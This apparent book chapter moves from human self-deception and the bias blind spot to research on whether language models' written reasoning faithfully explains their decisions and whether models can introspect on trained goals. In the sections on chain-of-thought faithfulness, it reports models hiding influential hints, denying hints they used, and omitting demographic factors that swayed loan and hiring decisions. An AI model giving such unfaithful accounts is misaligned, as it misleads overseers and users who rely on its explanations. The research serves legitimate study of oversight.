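People could protect themselves against self-deception if they noticed when their motives were biasing them. Pronin, Lin and Ross, in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), found that people think they are less prone to bias than others are. The researchers first gave 24 Stanford students neutral descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success but blaming failure on circumstances. Another was letting self-interest influence one's judgement of the greater good, as Ingrid does. The students rated from 1 to 9 how strongly they and the average American showed each bias.

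| Survey | What participants rated | Average rating of themselves | Average rating of others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 students, compared with the average American | Eight biases | 5.31 | 6.75 |
| 30 students, compared with the average classmate | The same eight biases | 5.05 | 5.85 |
| The same 30 students | Three failings that people tend to notice in themselves | 5.68 | 5.05 |

The second group, who compared themselves with their classmates, also rated themselves as less biased overall. They had less reason to do so than the first group, since students at a selective university might reasonably think that they reason better than the average American. The gap was smaller in the second group, however, and was statistically significant for only four of the eight biases taken separately. The effect of self-interest on judgements of the greater good was not one of the four.

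The three noticeable failings were procrastination, fear of public speaking, and underestimating how long a task will take. The students rated themselves slightly worse than their classmates on these, though the difference could have been due to chance. If they had only wanted to flatter themselves, they would have claimed to be better on these too. Pronin and colleagues suggest that people admit to failings whose effects they can see. A third survey, of 76 travellers at San Francisco airport, again found that people claimed to be less prone than others to the original eight biases but not to the three failings.

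In a further study, people who had rated themselves better than average read how this tendency might have affected their ratings, but still insisted that the ratings were accurate. In another, people took a test of social intelligence and judged whether it was a good test. Each person thought self-interest had biased their partner's judgement but not their own, although both had judged the test in similarly self-serving ways.

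Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, also found the effect in two experiments with 1,057 participants and 18 biases, but they think it may come partly from how researchers ask the questions. Surveys typically begin with a statement that people in general show a bias. Participants may take this as information about the average person, but not about themselves, and rate the average person accordingly. This possibility weakens the evidence from surveys, but it is less clear how it would explain the social intelligence test, where participants assessed particular judgements that they and their partners had just made.

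### Why looking inward can make things worse

Pronin (2007) gives two main reasons for the blind spot besides the wish to think well of oneself. People are convinced that they see the world as it is, so they conclude that anyone who disagrees must be biased. And to judge whether they themselves are biased, they rely heavily on introspection, although bias tends to operate outside consciousness.

Mandel and colleagues report that Emily Pronin and Matthew Kugler asked people how they had judged whether they or others were prone to a bias. People relied more on searching their own thoughts for suspicious motives when judging themselves, and more on how people generally behave when judging others.

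Searching your own thoughts for bias can mislead you if you overestimate your ability to detect it. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 50% chance that self-interest biased her choice of whom to promote. She searches her thoughts and finds no sign of it. If such a bias leaves a sign that she could find only one time in ten, and an unbiased choice never leaves one, she should lower her estimate only to about 47%. But if she thinks she would find a sign nine times in ten, she will lower it to about 9% and be far more confident that her choice was unbiased than the search justifies.

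For Ingrid the search is even more misleading. She finds no selfish motive, and she also finds vivid memories of worrying about the clients, because the bias affected what she worried about. The longer she reviews her thoughts, the more of these memories she will find. She would do better to judge herself as she judges others, by asking how people usually vote on proposals that would abolish their jobs.

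### When a made-up reason is useful

A person who rationalises makes up a reason after acting and then comes to believe it. In "Rationalization is Rational" (2020), the psychologist Fiery Cushman argues that rationalising can be useful. Instincts, habits and social norms guide much of what people do, and may contain information that people have never put into words. A person can extract some of this information, and use it in later reasoning, by inventing the beliefs and desires that would have made an action sensible.

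For example, a cook boils red kidney beans hard for ten minutes because her grandmother always did. When someone asks why, she decides she must be doing it to make the beans safe. That was never her reason, but undercooked kidney beans are poisonous. Now that she believes this, she can work out that putting dried beans straight into a slow cooker would be risky.

Cushman accepts that the explanation is a fiction about what caused the behaviour, but claims that it is useful. The cook, for example, has learned something true about beans from a false explanation of her own behaviour.

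But this works only if whatever guided the behaviour was a good guide to the subject of the invented reason. The grandmother's practice was a good guide to cooking beans, but Ingrid's attachment to her post is a poor guide to what would help homeless people. If she infers from her vote that the merger must have been dangerous for them, she acquires a false belief about mergers as well as about herself, and she may rely on it when another merger is proposed. Cushman could accept this case and still hold that rationalisation helps more often than it harms, but that would not help someone who needs to know what she is pursuing.

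### Power and good intentions

Eliezer Yudkowsky applies a similar idea to power in *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008). He suggests that a revolutionary may sincerely believe himself morally superior to a corrupt regime, overthrow it, and then become corrupt himself, without ever having planned to. Yudkowsky's argument can be set out in four steps:

1. People whose ancestors gained power and used it for themselves inherited tendencies that had helped those ancestors to reproduce.
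2. As a result, people may seek power for what they take to be the good of the group, and then use it to benefit themselves.
3. The impression that one's own rule would benefit everyone is therefore poor evidence that it would.
4. To the person who has it, this impression seems like a plain fact about the world.

He concludes that people should follow the rule "do not cheat to seize power", even when breaking it seems best for the group. He words the rule this way because someone told to distrust what *seems* beneficial will answer, "But in my case it really *would* be beneficial."

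The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others. Pronin and colleagues' work supports the fourth step, since it shows that people who disagree with others tend to think they themselves are being objective. Kunda's experiment and the test of social intelligence give the third step some support, because they suggest that people's interests can bias their sincere judgements. Neither involved power, so applying their results to it is an inference, though a reasonable one. Yudkowsky offers no experiment or historical data for the first two steps. His story about ancestors is plausible, but so are other explanations of why leaders become corrupt. For example, leaders may face new temptations or have fewer people around them who dare to object.

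His conclusion needs only the claim that self-interest often biases people's judgement about whether they should have power, and that they find it hard to see when this is happening. It would hold even without the evolutionary story. Yudkowsky also imagines creatures with the opposite bias, who overestimate the harm their own gains do to others. They would need a rule to benefit themselves even when it seemed wrong, because otherwise they would be afraid to breathe in case they used someone else's oxygen.

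Yudkowsky also claimed that a well-designed AI would not need the human rule, because corruption by power is a specific biological adaptation that would not appear spontaneously in its code. This claim is uncertain if the first two steps are. Training could also lead an AI system to assess its own usefulness in a biased way, even though it has no ancestors who seized power.

People can follow the rule without knowing their own motives. Suppose the trustees are due to vote on whether to replace Ingrid, and she is convinced that the clients would suffer if they did. She considers hiding an unfavourable report until after the vote. The rule requires her to hand it over, whether she is thinking of the clients or of her post.

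## What language models leave out when they explain a decision

Nobody has a transcript of Ingrid's thoughts as she weighed up the merger. Many language models leave something like one, because they write out their reasoning before they answer, but that text often omits whatever decided the answer.

### What written reasoning is

A language model produces text in small pieces, and each piece depends on all the text before it. If the model writes reasoning steps before its answer, the answer depends partly on those steps, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. Developers train *reasoning models* to write long chains of thought, usually in a separate passage before the reply to the user.

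A model's answer depends on the question as well as on the reasoning steps it writes. A detail in the question can therefore affect the answer directly or by changing the steps, and the steps don't have to mention the detail in either case. For example, a loan applicant's casual tone could lead a model to describe his debts more negatively and then reject him, without mentioning his tone.

Written reasoning is *faithful* if it matches how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model would have answered B to a chemistry question but switches to C because the prompt mentions that a professor favours C. Its reasoning would be unfaithful if it discussed only chemistry and omitted the professor, even though every sentence in it might be true. It would also be unfaithful if it invented a chemical rule that favours C or denied the professor's influence. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes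 cases of such denial, in which models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" while using one.

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines models that were told to stay faithful to a source text and sometimes departed from it. When GPT-4o did so, its reasoning mostly discussed the document's structure and never mentioned the departure. Claude Sonnet's reasoning usually justified the departure, for instance by arguing that the source was misinformation. The paper considers Claude's pattern more dangerous because the reasoning looks responsible to anyone who hasn't seen the original instruction. But Claude's reasoning may have given the real cause of the departure and left out only that the task was to follow the source.

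### Hints that change an answer

Research on this question largely began with a 2023 paper by Miles Turpin and colleagues, who built biases into prompts, such as a pattern in the positions of the correct answers. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the biases shifted the models' answers, but the models didn't mention them in their reasoning.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Young reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

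Young then ran a similar experiment on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with hints pointing to a wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer. Each model acknowledged between 39.7% and 89.9% of influential hints. Overall, the models acknowledged 79.4% of those presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer.

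DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints in this experiment, almost twice the earlier figure. Young's hints were more explicit, his judge counted more things as an acknowledgement, and the provider may have updated the model. A different way of judging the same texts raised the average acknowledgement rate across all 12 models from 69.7% to 82.6%. These percentages depend on the test conditions, so they can't serve as a general score for a model's honesty. Some of the answer switches may also have been due to chance, since each model answered each question only once without a hint.

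In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) used a rough keyword count and found that models mentioned hints in about 87.5% of their reasoning passages but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement. But the prompt asked them to select an answer, not to list what had influenced them, so a short answer that omits the hint is weak evidence of suppression. Cases in which neither the reasoning nor the answer mentions the hint are more informative. They made up 11.8% of the 10,506 cases analysed.

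### Finding factors that nobody planted

In hint experiments, the researchers already know which influence to look for. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, developed a method for finding influences that nobody planted. They looked for factors that systematically shift a model's decisions but that its reasoning rarely cites. They call these factors biases, without implying that they are unfair. The method has four steps:

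1. *Propose factors.* A program sorts the applications into ten groups of similar ones and takes three from each group. A language model reads these 30 applications and lists features that might sway a biased person. It doesn't see any of the decisions of the model under test.
2. *Vary the applications.* For each factor, another model writes two versions of an application that should differ only in that factor. A further model checks them for other differences. This check removed 42% of the proposed factors.
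3. *Test the decisions.* The model under test decides on both versions. Pairs with the same decision give no evidence of influence, so the test uses only the pairs where the decision flips.
4. *Count the mentions.* Another model reads the reasoning for the flipped pairs and judges whether it cites the factor as a justification. Merely repeating a detail from the application doesn't count. The researchers discard any factor that the reasoning cites in more than 30% of the flipped pairs.

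An invented example shows how the third step works. Suppose that out of 1,000 pairs, 60 flip in favour of women and 30 in favour of men. Women then have an approval rate three percentage points higher. If gender made no difference, the 90 flips should split about evenly, and the test measures how surprising the actual split is:

$$\frac{(60-30)^2}{60+30}=10$$

A value this large would occur by chance about 16 times in 10,000 (a probability of 0.0016). That would be convincing for a single factor, but a search through 100 factors will turn up some unlikely results by chance. The method therefore divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of factors. With 100 factors the threshold is 0.0005, so this result would not count as significant.

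Arcuschin and colleagues applied the method to seven models released in 2025, using 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications.

| Task | What models favoured without usually citing it (number of models) |
|---|---|
| Hiring | Women (5), names associated with Black people (5), ability in Spanish (1) |
| Loans | Women (5), good English (3), formal tone (2), ethnic minorities (2), minority religions (1) |
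| University admissions | Ethnic minorities (4), women (3) |

The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. To check the method, the researchers instructed one model to apply 40 biases secretly and 40 openly. The method detected 34 of the secret biases and correctly excluded all the open ones.

### The loan case

Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher when the applicant belonged to a minority religion. In one pair, the applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. Claude rejected one, citing his debt relative to his income, and approved the other, saying that his creditworthiness outweighed the same debt. Neither explanation gave religion as a reason.

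Debt may have been a real consideration in both decisions, but it can't explain why they differed, because it was the same in both. A reader who saw only one text couldn't discover this, just as the charity's trustees couldn't have learned about the director's motive from a single merger.

A single flipped pair doesn't prove that religion changed the decision. The models' answers vary randomly, and Arcuschin and colleagues collected only one answer to each version, so some pairs would flip even if the two versions were identical. The published figures imply that roughly 350 of the 2,500 pairs flipped, with about 90 more flips in favour of the minority religion than against it. Claude cited religion in 12.4% of the flipped pairs, or about 44. If religion mattered in all 44, Claude might have cited it in as many as half of the decisions that religion affected.

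The effect of ethnicity is harder to explain away. Claude approved 6 percentage points more loans for members of ethnic minorities, again about 90 decisions, but it cited ethnicity in only about three flipped pairs. In one pair, a janitor reported an annual income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude wrote that the income was inconsistent with his job and suggested possible fraud. When it described him as African American, Claude called the income strong. Suspected fraud is a good reason to refuse a loan, so the first explanation may have given a real cause of the decision but left out what made Claude suspicious.

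The fourth step can also discard factors that models dismiss, because the researchers count dismissing a factor as citing it. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, sometimes described demographic details in loan applications as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If those details did affect its decisions, that denial was false and could mislead a reader more than silence would. Yet the method would discard the factor if Grok wrote this often enough, so the table mostly leaves out influences that models deny.

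Models can also cite a factor in one task and omit it in another. In one hiring test, good English raised the acceptance rate by 21.5 percentage points and appeared in the reasoning 79% of the time. In loan decisions, it raised Gemma 3 12B's approval rate by 3.5 points, and Gemma cited it in only 1% of the pairs where the decision flipped.

### Is leaving something out a fault?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that researchers confuse incomplete reasoning with unfaithful reasoning. A short text can't describe everything that happens inside a model, and models write out their reasoning to reach an answer, not to list what influenced it. Similarly, the steps a student writes down for a math problem can be genuine even if they leave out the remark that made her choose one method over another.

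They support this with an experiment in which they pasted reasoning from one prompt into another. They first collected reasoning that a model had written after a hint but that didn't mention the hint. They then gave the model the same question without the hint, followed by this reasoning. If $x$ is the question, $c$ the model's ordinary reasoning and $c_h$ the reasoning it wrote after the hint, the effect is the average of

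$$p_h(x,c_h)-p_h(x,c)$$

where $p_h$ is the probability of the answer the hint suggested. With hints from a supposed professor, the effect was positive for all three small models they tested. The reasoning had therefore carried some of the hint's influence without mentioning the hint, and was more than a story told after the fact.

They also found that a model may mention a hint if it gets more attempts. With 16 attempts, Gemma 3 4B mentioned the professor at least once in nearly 90% of cases. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its attempts would do equally well:

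$$1-(1-0.13)^{16}\approx 0.89$$

Zaman and Srivastava also acknowledge that their automatic judge was poor at recognising mentions of a hint.

Their distinction is sound and is a good reason not to call every omission deceptive. But someone who wants to know why a model rejected a loan application needs to know the missing factor, however useful the rest of the reasoning was to the model. Researchers can also ask a model directly for an explanation. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes planting a reason in a model's own reasoning, such as a hatred of humans that led it to avoid mentioning Einstein. It reports that models don't mention the planted reason's influence when asked to explain themselves.

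Written reasoning also influences some answers more than others. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) measures this influence by inserting errors into the reasoning, and links the difference to task difficulty.

### The newest measurements

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani et al., August 2026) reports results for 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. One scenario concerns a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The model could learn the user's political views from the user's message or from a software tool's output. Either source gave a plain summary of those views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them.

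Gema and colleagues counted how often a model's reasoning stated a decision to suit the user's views. A mention of those views wasn't enough, because a model might note that a user is conservative and then argue the conservative side without writing that it had decided to suit the user. If half of a model's answers follow the user's preference, and the reasoning states that decision for 40% of those, then 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of all its answers follow the preference without a stated decision.

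All 15 models stated the decision less often when the information came from a tool, and less often when they had to infer the preference. They followed the preference without stating the decision 3 to 21 percentage points more often when the information came from a tool. The wording was the same whether or not the information came from a tool, so it can't explain this gap.

Part of the gap may be coincidence, however. Each scenario appeared once with each of two opposing preferences, so a model that always argued the same side would agree with the user about half the time. The researchers reduced this problem by excluding cases where the model took a firm position without any information about the user. But if information from tools influences models less, more of their agreement with the user will be accidental, and in those cases the model will have made no decision to agree that it could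 state.

Instructing the models to name their sources narrowed the gap for seven of them. In four of those seven, the gap narrowed mainly because unstated decisions became more common when the preference came from the user's message.

A second language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, also tried to detect which answers followed the user's preference. It scored between 0.71 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Giving it the written reasoning as well as the answer improved its score by at most 0.019, so the reasoning added little to what it could detect from the answer alone. A weaker detector gained slightly more from the reasoning.

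### Causes that are not goals

Many factors that change a model's decisions, such as the names of a program's inputs, have nothing to do with the model's goals. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looks for the causes of unexpected behaviour in ordinary use by editing prompts and running the model again. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short program that picks a random whole number, writing that the number would be between 2 and 9 when it could be as high as 11. The program called its two inputs "max" and "min", although it didn't use them as a maximum and a minimum. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

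Karvonen and colleagues mostly studied models without written reasoning. When they applied the method to reasoning models, they found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even from the reasoning.

The loan case is less clear. Across the three tasks, all the gender effects that Arcuschin and colleagues classed as unmentioned favoured women, and all such race or ethnicity effects favoured minorities. They suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for discrimination, though they have no direct evidence for this. A goal of helping disadvantaged people would produce this pattern, but so would a habit of reading their applications more generously. Claude could acquire that habit without aiming at any outcome, just as people can like sugar without thinking about survival.

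Even if Claude had written "I approved this loan partly because of his religion", we would not know whether it was pursuing a goal or acting out of habit. Claude might have favoured members of minority religions to make sure they got their loans. One could test this by adding to both applications that another bank had already guaranteed the applicant the same loan. If that was Claude's goal, the difference in approval rates should disappear. If the difference remained, a habit would be a better explanation, though Claude might have some other goal, such as appearing fair. Arcuschin and colleagues did not run such a test, so their results show that religion affected Claude's decisions, but not what Claude was trying to achieve, if anything.

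## Whether a language model can report goals it was trained to have

Nobody knew what Claude was aiming at when it approved more loans for members of minority religions, so nobody could have checked its answer to the question "What do you want?" Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing a preference and *fine-tuning* a model to have it, which means training an existing model further on examples that fit the preference. Because they chose the preference, they know the right answer. If none of the examples states the preference in words, the model can't simply repeat a description it has read.

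### Dispositions that nobody described to the model

Jan Betley and colleagues used this method in 2025. They fine-tuned models to have broad tendencies, such as seeking or avoiding risk, and the models could then describe these tendencies with significant accuracy, although nothing in the conversation hinted at them (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, *Self-Interpretability*, 2025). *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned to write insecure code produced statements such as "The code I write is insecure".

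Another of Betley's experiments used a game called Make Me Say, in which the model has something closer to a goal in the ordinary sense. It tries to get someone to say a target word, such as "ring", in conversation without using the word or letting the person guess its goal. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated all three experiments with open-weight models. For example, they asked models that had learned the game which of ten words they wanted the user to say, or asked for a film title containing the word.

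With the smallest form of fine-tuning tested, the models' answers matched their training 100% of the time for risk, 85% for insecure code, 66% for "ring" and 56% for "spring". Some of the questions about risk and code had only two natural answers, so a model could often have guessed correctly, but it would rarely have picked "ring" out of ten words by chance.

These results may have a simple explanation. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, its *activations*, and transforms them in a series of *layers*. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning often does little more than add the same numbers to the activations for every input, which pushes the model towards a general concept. A push towards risk would make a model choose gambles and also answer "risk" when asked what it prefers. Similarly,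 a man who has fallen in love with sailing may book sailing holidays and also think of boats first when he describes himself. His description is true, but he didn't arrive at it by examining how he chooses holidays.

Bozoukov and colleagues found that adding one fixed list of numbers, without any other fine-tuning, produced almost the same rates of correct self-description. The lists for risk and for insecure code had almost nothing in common, and using one task's list on the other gave correct answers only 10% to 22% of the time. This counts against the idea that the models had a general ability to observe themselves. The explanation is less complete for Make Me Say, because a model simply pushed towards rings might say the word itself and lose the game.

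### Predicting a choice without knowing the reason for it

A model might know things about itself that nobody could learn by studying its behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested this by asking models to predict how they would answer hypothetical questions, such as whether they would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options or whether the number they gave would be even. They then asked the models the original questions and compared the answers with the predictions.

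Before training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. After fine-tuning on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, GPT-4o's accuracy on new sets of questions rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. The researchers also trained models to predict each other's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did, although both were trained on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour with further training, its predictions about itself changed too.

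Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may work out internally what it would answer and then report the property it was asked about. Similarly, a woman asked whether she would order dessert can imagine the menu and find out what she would choose, but she may still be wrong about why. The translator could predict that she would answer the agency within minutes without knowing that she was protecting her income. As Plunkett and colleagues point out, the experiment tests what models know about their outputs, not about the processes that produce them.

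The models also struggled to predict properties of longer outputs, such as stories. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* raises the possibility that a model predicts its own behavior better than another model can only because the two differ in their training data or built-in tendencies. The change in predictions after further training makes this less likely, but doesn't rule it out.

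### Preferences that nobody could guess

Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models could report how they weighed different considerations. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom chose between things of one kind. Macbeth chose between flats, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. Each option had five attributes, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. A character always chose the option whose attributes had the higher weighted sum.

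Suppose Macbeth's weight is 90 for ceiling height and −60 for floor area, and two flats differ only in these features. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first scores 0.9 for height and 0.8 for area, so its total is 81 − 48 = 33. The second scores 0.5 and 0.1, so its total is 45 − 6 = 39. Macbeth takes the second flat because it is smaller, even though its ceiling is lower. Someone who saw only this choice could conclude that he likes low ceilings, but a longer series of choices would show that he prefers high ones.

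The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. They then had the models make new choices for the characters and calculated the weights that best fitted those choices. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute. Finally, they trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half.

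| What the models reported on | Stage of training | Correlation with actual weights, GPT-4o | Correlation with actual weights, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed preferences | Before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Installed preferences | After fine-tuning on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Installed preferences | After training in self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Preferences the models already had | Before training in self-report | 0.46 | 0.40 |
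| Preferences the models already had | After training in self-report | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The first row is a control against guessing, because the original models would also have done well if common sense about flats were enough. The fine-tuned models couldn't have inferred their weights from their own choices either, because the choices and the reports were in separate conversations. In the last two rows, the models chose on behalf of new characters for whom the researchers had installed no preferences, so self-report training had done more than teach the models to recite random weights.

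A correlation of 0.54 is still modest. At that level, the reported weights accounted for about 29% of the variation in the actual weights, and at 0.74 they accounted for about 55%. The best result that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people is about 0.80.

The models may have been reporting Macbeth's preferences rather than their own. A buyer's agent who had studied 50 of Macbeth's choices could choose flats for him and describe his taste without sharing it. If GPT-4o learned about Macbeth in the same way, it could describe what it was trying to satisfy when it chose for him, but the experiment would be weak evidence that it could report a goal of its own.

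### Four conditions for introspection

An accurate report can come from many sources, so Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for introspective awareness:

- *Accuracy.* The model's description of its internal state must be true.
- *Grounding.* The description must depend on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model may correctly call itself a transformer, the usual design for language models, only because training taught it to.
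- *Internality.* The influence must not pass through the model's own output. A model that notices from its earlier replies that it keeps mentioning cats does not meet this condition.
- *Metacognitive representation.* The model must register the state as a state of its own before reporting it. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love", then ask what it is thinking about. It may start a sentence with "I am thinking about" and finish it with the word it was about to say anyway.

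An agent can have true beliefs about its goals without meeting all of these conditions. If the translator discovers her goal by noticing her empty Fridays, she learns something true about herself, but not by introspection in Lindsey's sense. The second condition matters most to anyone relying on a report, because an ungrounded report may stay the same when the goal changes.

### A stored fact about oneself

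Plunkett and colleagues' experiment does not establish grounding. Fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices might have made the model choose small flats and, separately, stored the information that it gives floor area a negative weight. The model would then answer questions about the weights by retrieving this information, without using whatever produces its choices. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes this as the possibility that the reports reflect stored self-knowledge rather than monitoring. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and take no position on whether their models introspected.

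A driver whose instructor once told him that he brakes late can repeat this accurately for years. If he gradually starts to brake earlier, he may still say he brakes late, because he is repeating what he was told and not observing how he drives. Similarly, a model with a stored description of its goals could report them correctly until further training changed what it pursued.

Training a model to give correct reports may not remove this problem. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) call it *causal bypass* when a report relies on something correlated with an internal state but not on the state itself. They found that ordinary fine-tuning on self-reports led to causal bypass. When they instead altered the internal values and trained the model to report the altered ones, its reports became more accurate, particularly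 on unfamiliar data. Plunkett and colleagues trained their models on correct reports but did not alter the weights to test whether the reports changed accordingly, so the improvement from 0.54 to 0.74 is harder to interpret.

A report can depend on a model's internal state and still be a poor measure of it. *Don't Ask* (2026) describes models rating their own states numerically. The ratings changed when the researchers altered the models' activations along emotional dimensions, so they depended on internal states. But they weren't specific to the state being rated, and asking for a rating disturbed that state. Similarly, asking people what they believe can lead them to form a new belief.

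### Looking for a shared cause

A model's reports are more likely to be grounded if the same part of the model produces both its reports and its choices. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for such a part. They fine-tuned the open-weight model Qwen3-32B on the choices of 100 characters and compared two versions saved at different points during training. They never trained it to report its weights.

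In the earlier version, the weights implied by the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the ones the researchers intended, but the weights it reported correlated at only about 0.25 with the ones it was using. In the later version, these figures were 0.92 and 0.83. The model had therefore learned to act on the preferences well before it could describe them accurately.

To find out what had changed, the researchers removed the effects of fine-tuning from one layer after another. In the later version, the preferences depended on layers five or six places earlier than before. The researchers suggest that the parts of the model that put information into words can use a preference only if an early enough layer supplies it. A further experiment supports this, in which a smaller model with 40 layers couldn't report its preferences accurately when the researchers trained every layer, but did markedly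 better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

They then taught new characters' preferences to both versions using 32 pairs of small add-ons, with one add-on in each pair attached to each version. Both add-ons in a pair learned the same character from the same data and chose well, but only the one attached to the later version reported accurately. For each add-on, the researchers estimated how much its components contributed to choosing and to reporting. The similarity between these two patterns of contribution averaged 0.34 for the add-ons that reported accurately and 0.08 for the others, where 1 would mean identical.

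These estimates don't prove a common cause, so the researchers also switched on only the components that mattered most for one task and measured how well those components reproduced the effect on the other task. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer components for the same result. This is good evidence that their reports drew on what drove their choices.

This doesn't completely answer the stored-fact objection, because a model might store the fact that Macbeth dislikes large flats and consult it both to choose and to report. But that fact would then be a cause of the choice, so a report based on it would be grounded even if the model never observed itself choosing. Similarly, a cook who follows a recipe card can explain why she added so much salt by rereading the card.

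Atkinson and colleagues' measure also can't certify an individual model, because the two groups' scores overlapped. They suggest that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports happen to be right but don't come from what drives its choices. The preferences were also much simpler than most goals, since each was a weighted sum of five attributes.

### Reporting an injected thought

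Lindsey tested grounding more directly by changing a model's internal state and seeing whether its report changed. To find the pattern for a word such as "bread", he recorded the model's activations after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told Claude that researchers might inject a thought into its activations, injected the pattern in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything. A trial counted as a success only if Claude coherently said yes, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept.

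Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the best layer and strength of injection. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. The injections also didn't make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions. In some failed trials, the injection affected what Claude wrote, but Claude didn't report it. For example, after an injection of "ocean", Claude denied noticing a thought and added that the ocean remained calm.

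In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into one of Claude's replies, where it made no sense. In its next reply, Claude said the word was an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into Claude's activations from before that word, Claude said it had meant to write it. This answer was partly grounded, because it depended on an earlier internal state, but it was false, because Lindsey had written the word. Participants in the choice-blindness experiments made a similar mistake when they gave reasons for choosing photographs they hadn't chosen.

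A model may also fail to report information it has. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected concepts into the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first part of a conversation, then stopped the injection before asking about it. When they asked a simple question, the injection raised the probability of a "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When they added a document explaining how a model could have access to its earlier states, the injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%. Readings from the model's later layers pointed strongly to "yes", but the last few layers weakened this signal.

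The document had the opposite effect on Llama 3.3 70B, reducing its accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Injections also changed Qwen's answers to some confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, so part of the effect may have been general uncertainty. Still, the readings from the later layers are a good reason not to treat a model's denial as proof that it lacks the information.

### Noticing a thought or noticing something odd

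Singh and colleagues object that a model could pass Lindsey's test just by detecting that something is unusual. In his experiment, the model's internal state was unusual only in trials with an injection. They therefore added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without any injection. Four open-weight models often classified these as injections, even when told to distinguish the two. Similarly, a woman who feels strange after a party may be sure that something has affected her without knowing whether it was the wine or the late night.

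They couldn't test Claude this way, because only Anthropic can alter its activations. In its successful trials, Claude also named the injected concept, which takes more than detecting that something is odd. But open-weight models are often poor at naming the concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites work by Lederman and Mahowald in which models could detect an anomaly but often made up the concept.

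Singh and colleagues also criticise studies in which a model predicts labels that researchers derived from its activations. Ji-An and colleagues used labels that divided sentences about everyday conduct into two groups. Simple classifiers given only the input predicted these labels as well as the model did, so the model may have been sorting the sentences by their meaning. When Singh and colleagues used labels unrelated to meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have achieved by always giving the most common label. Nisbett and Wilson had applied a similar standard to people, counting their explanations as evidence of awareness only if they were better than an observer's.

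Singh and colleagues think that a model could detect injections perfectly and still not introspect in the strong sense. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever certain numbers became too large, without representing its state as its own. They ask for evidence that the model has a separate process that represents its other processing.

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined how models detect injections. The researchers gave three small open-weight models a prompt with ten labelled words, injected a concept at one of the words or nowhere, and asked for the word's label or "none". On average, the models found the right word in 44% to 66% of injected trials, compared with 10% for random guessing among the words. They correctly answered "none" in 63% to 89% of the other trials. These averages overstate how well the models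 detect injected concepts in general, because the researchers used only the concepts that had worked best in preliminary tests. In one version of the task, LLaMA 3.1 8B reported an injection in most trials that had none.

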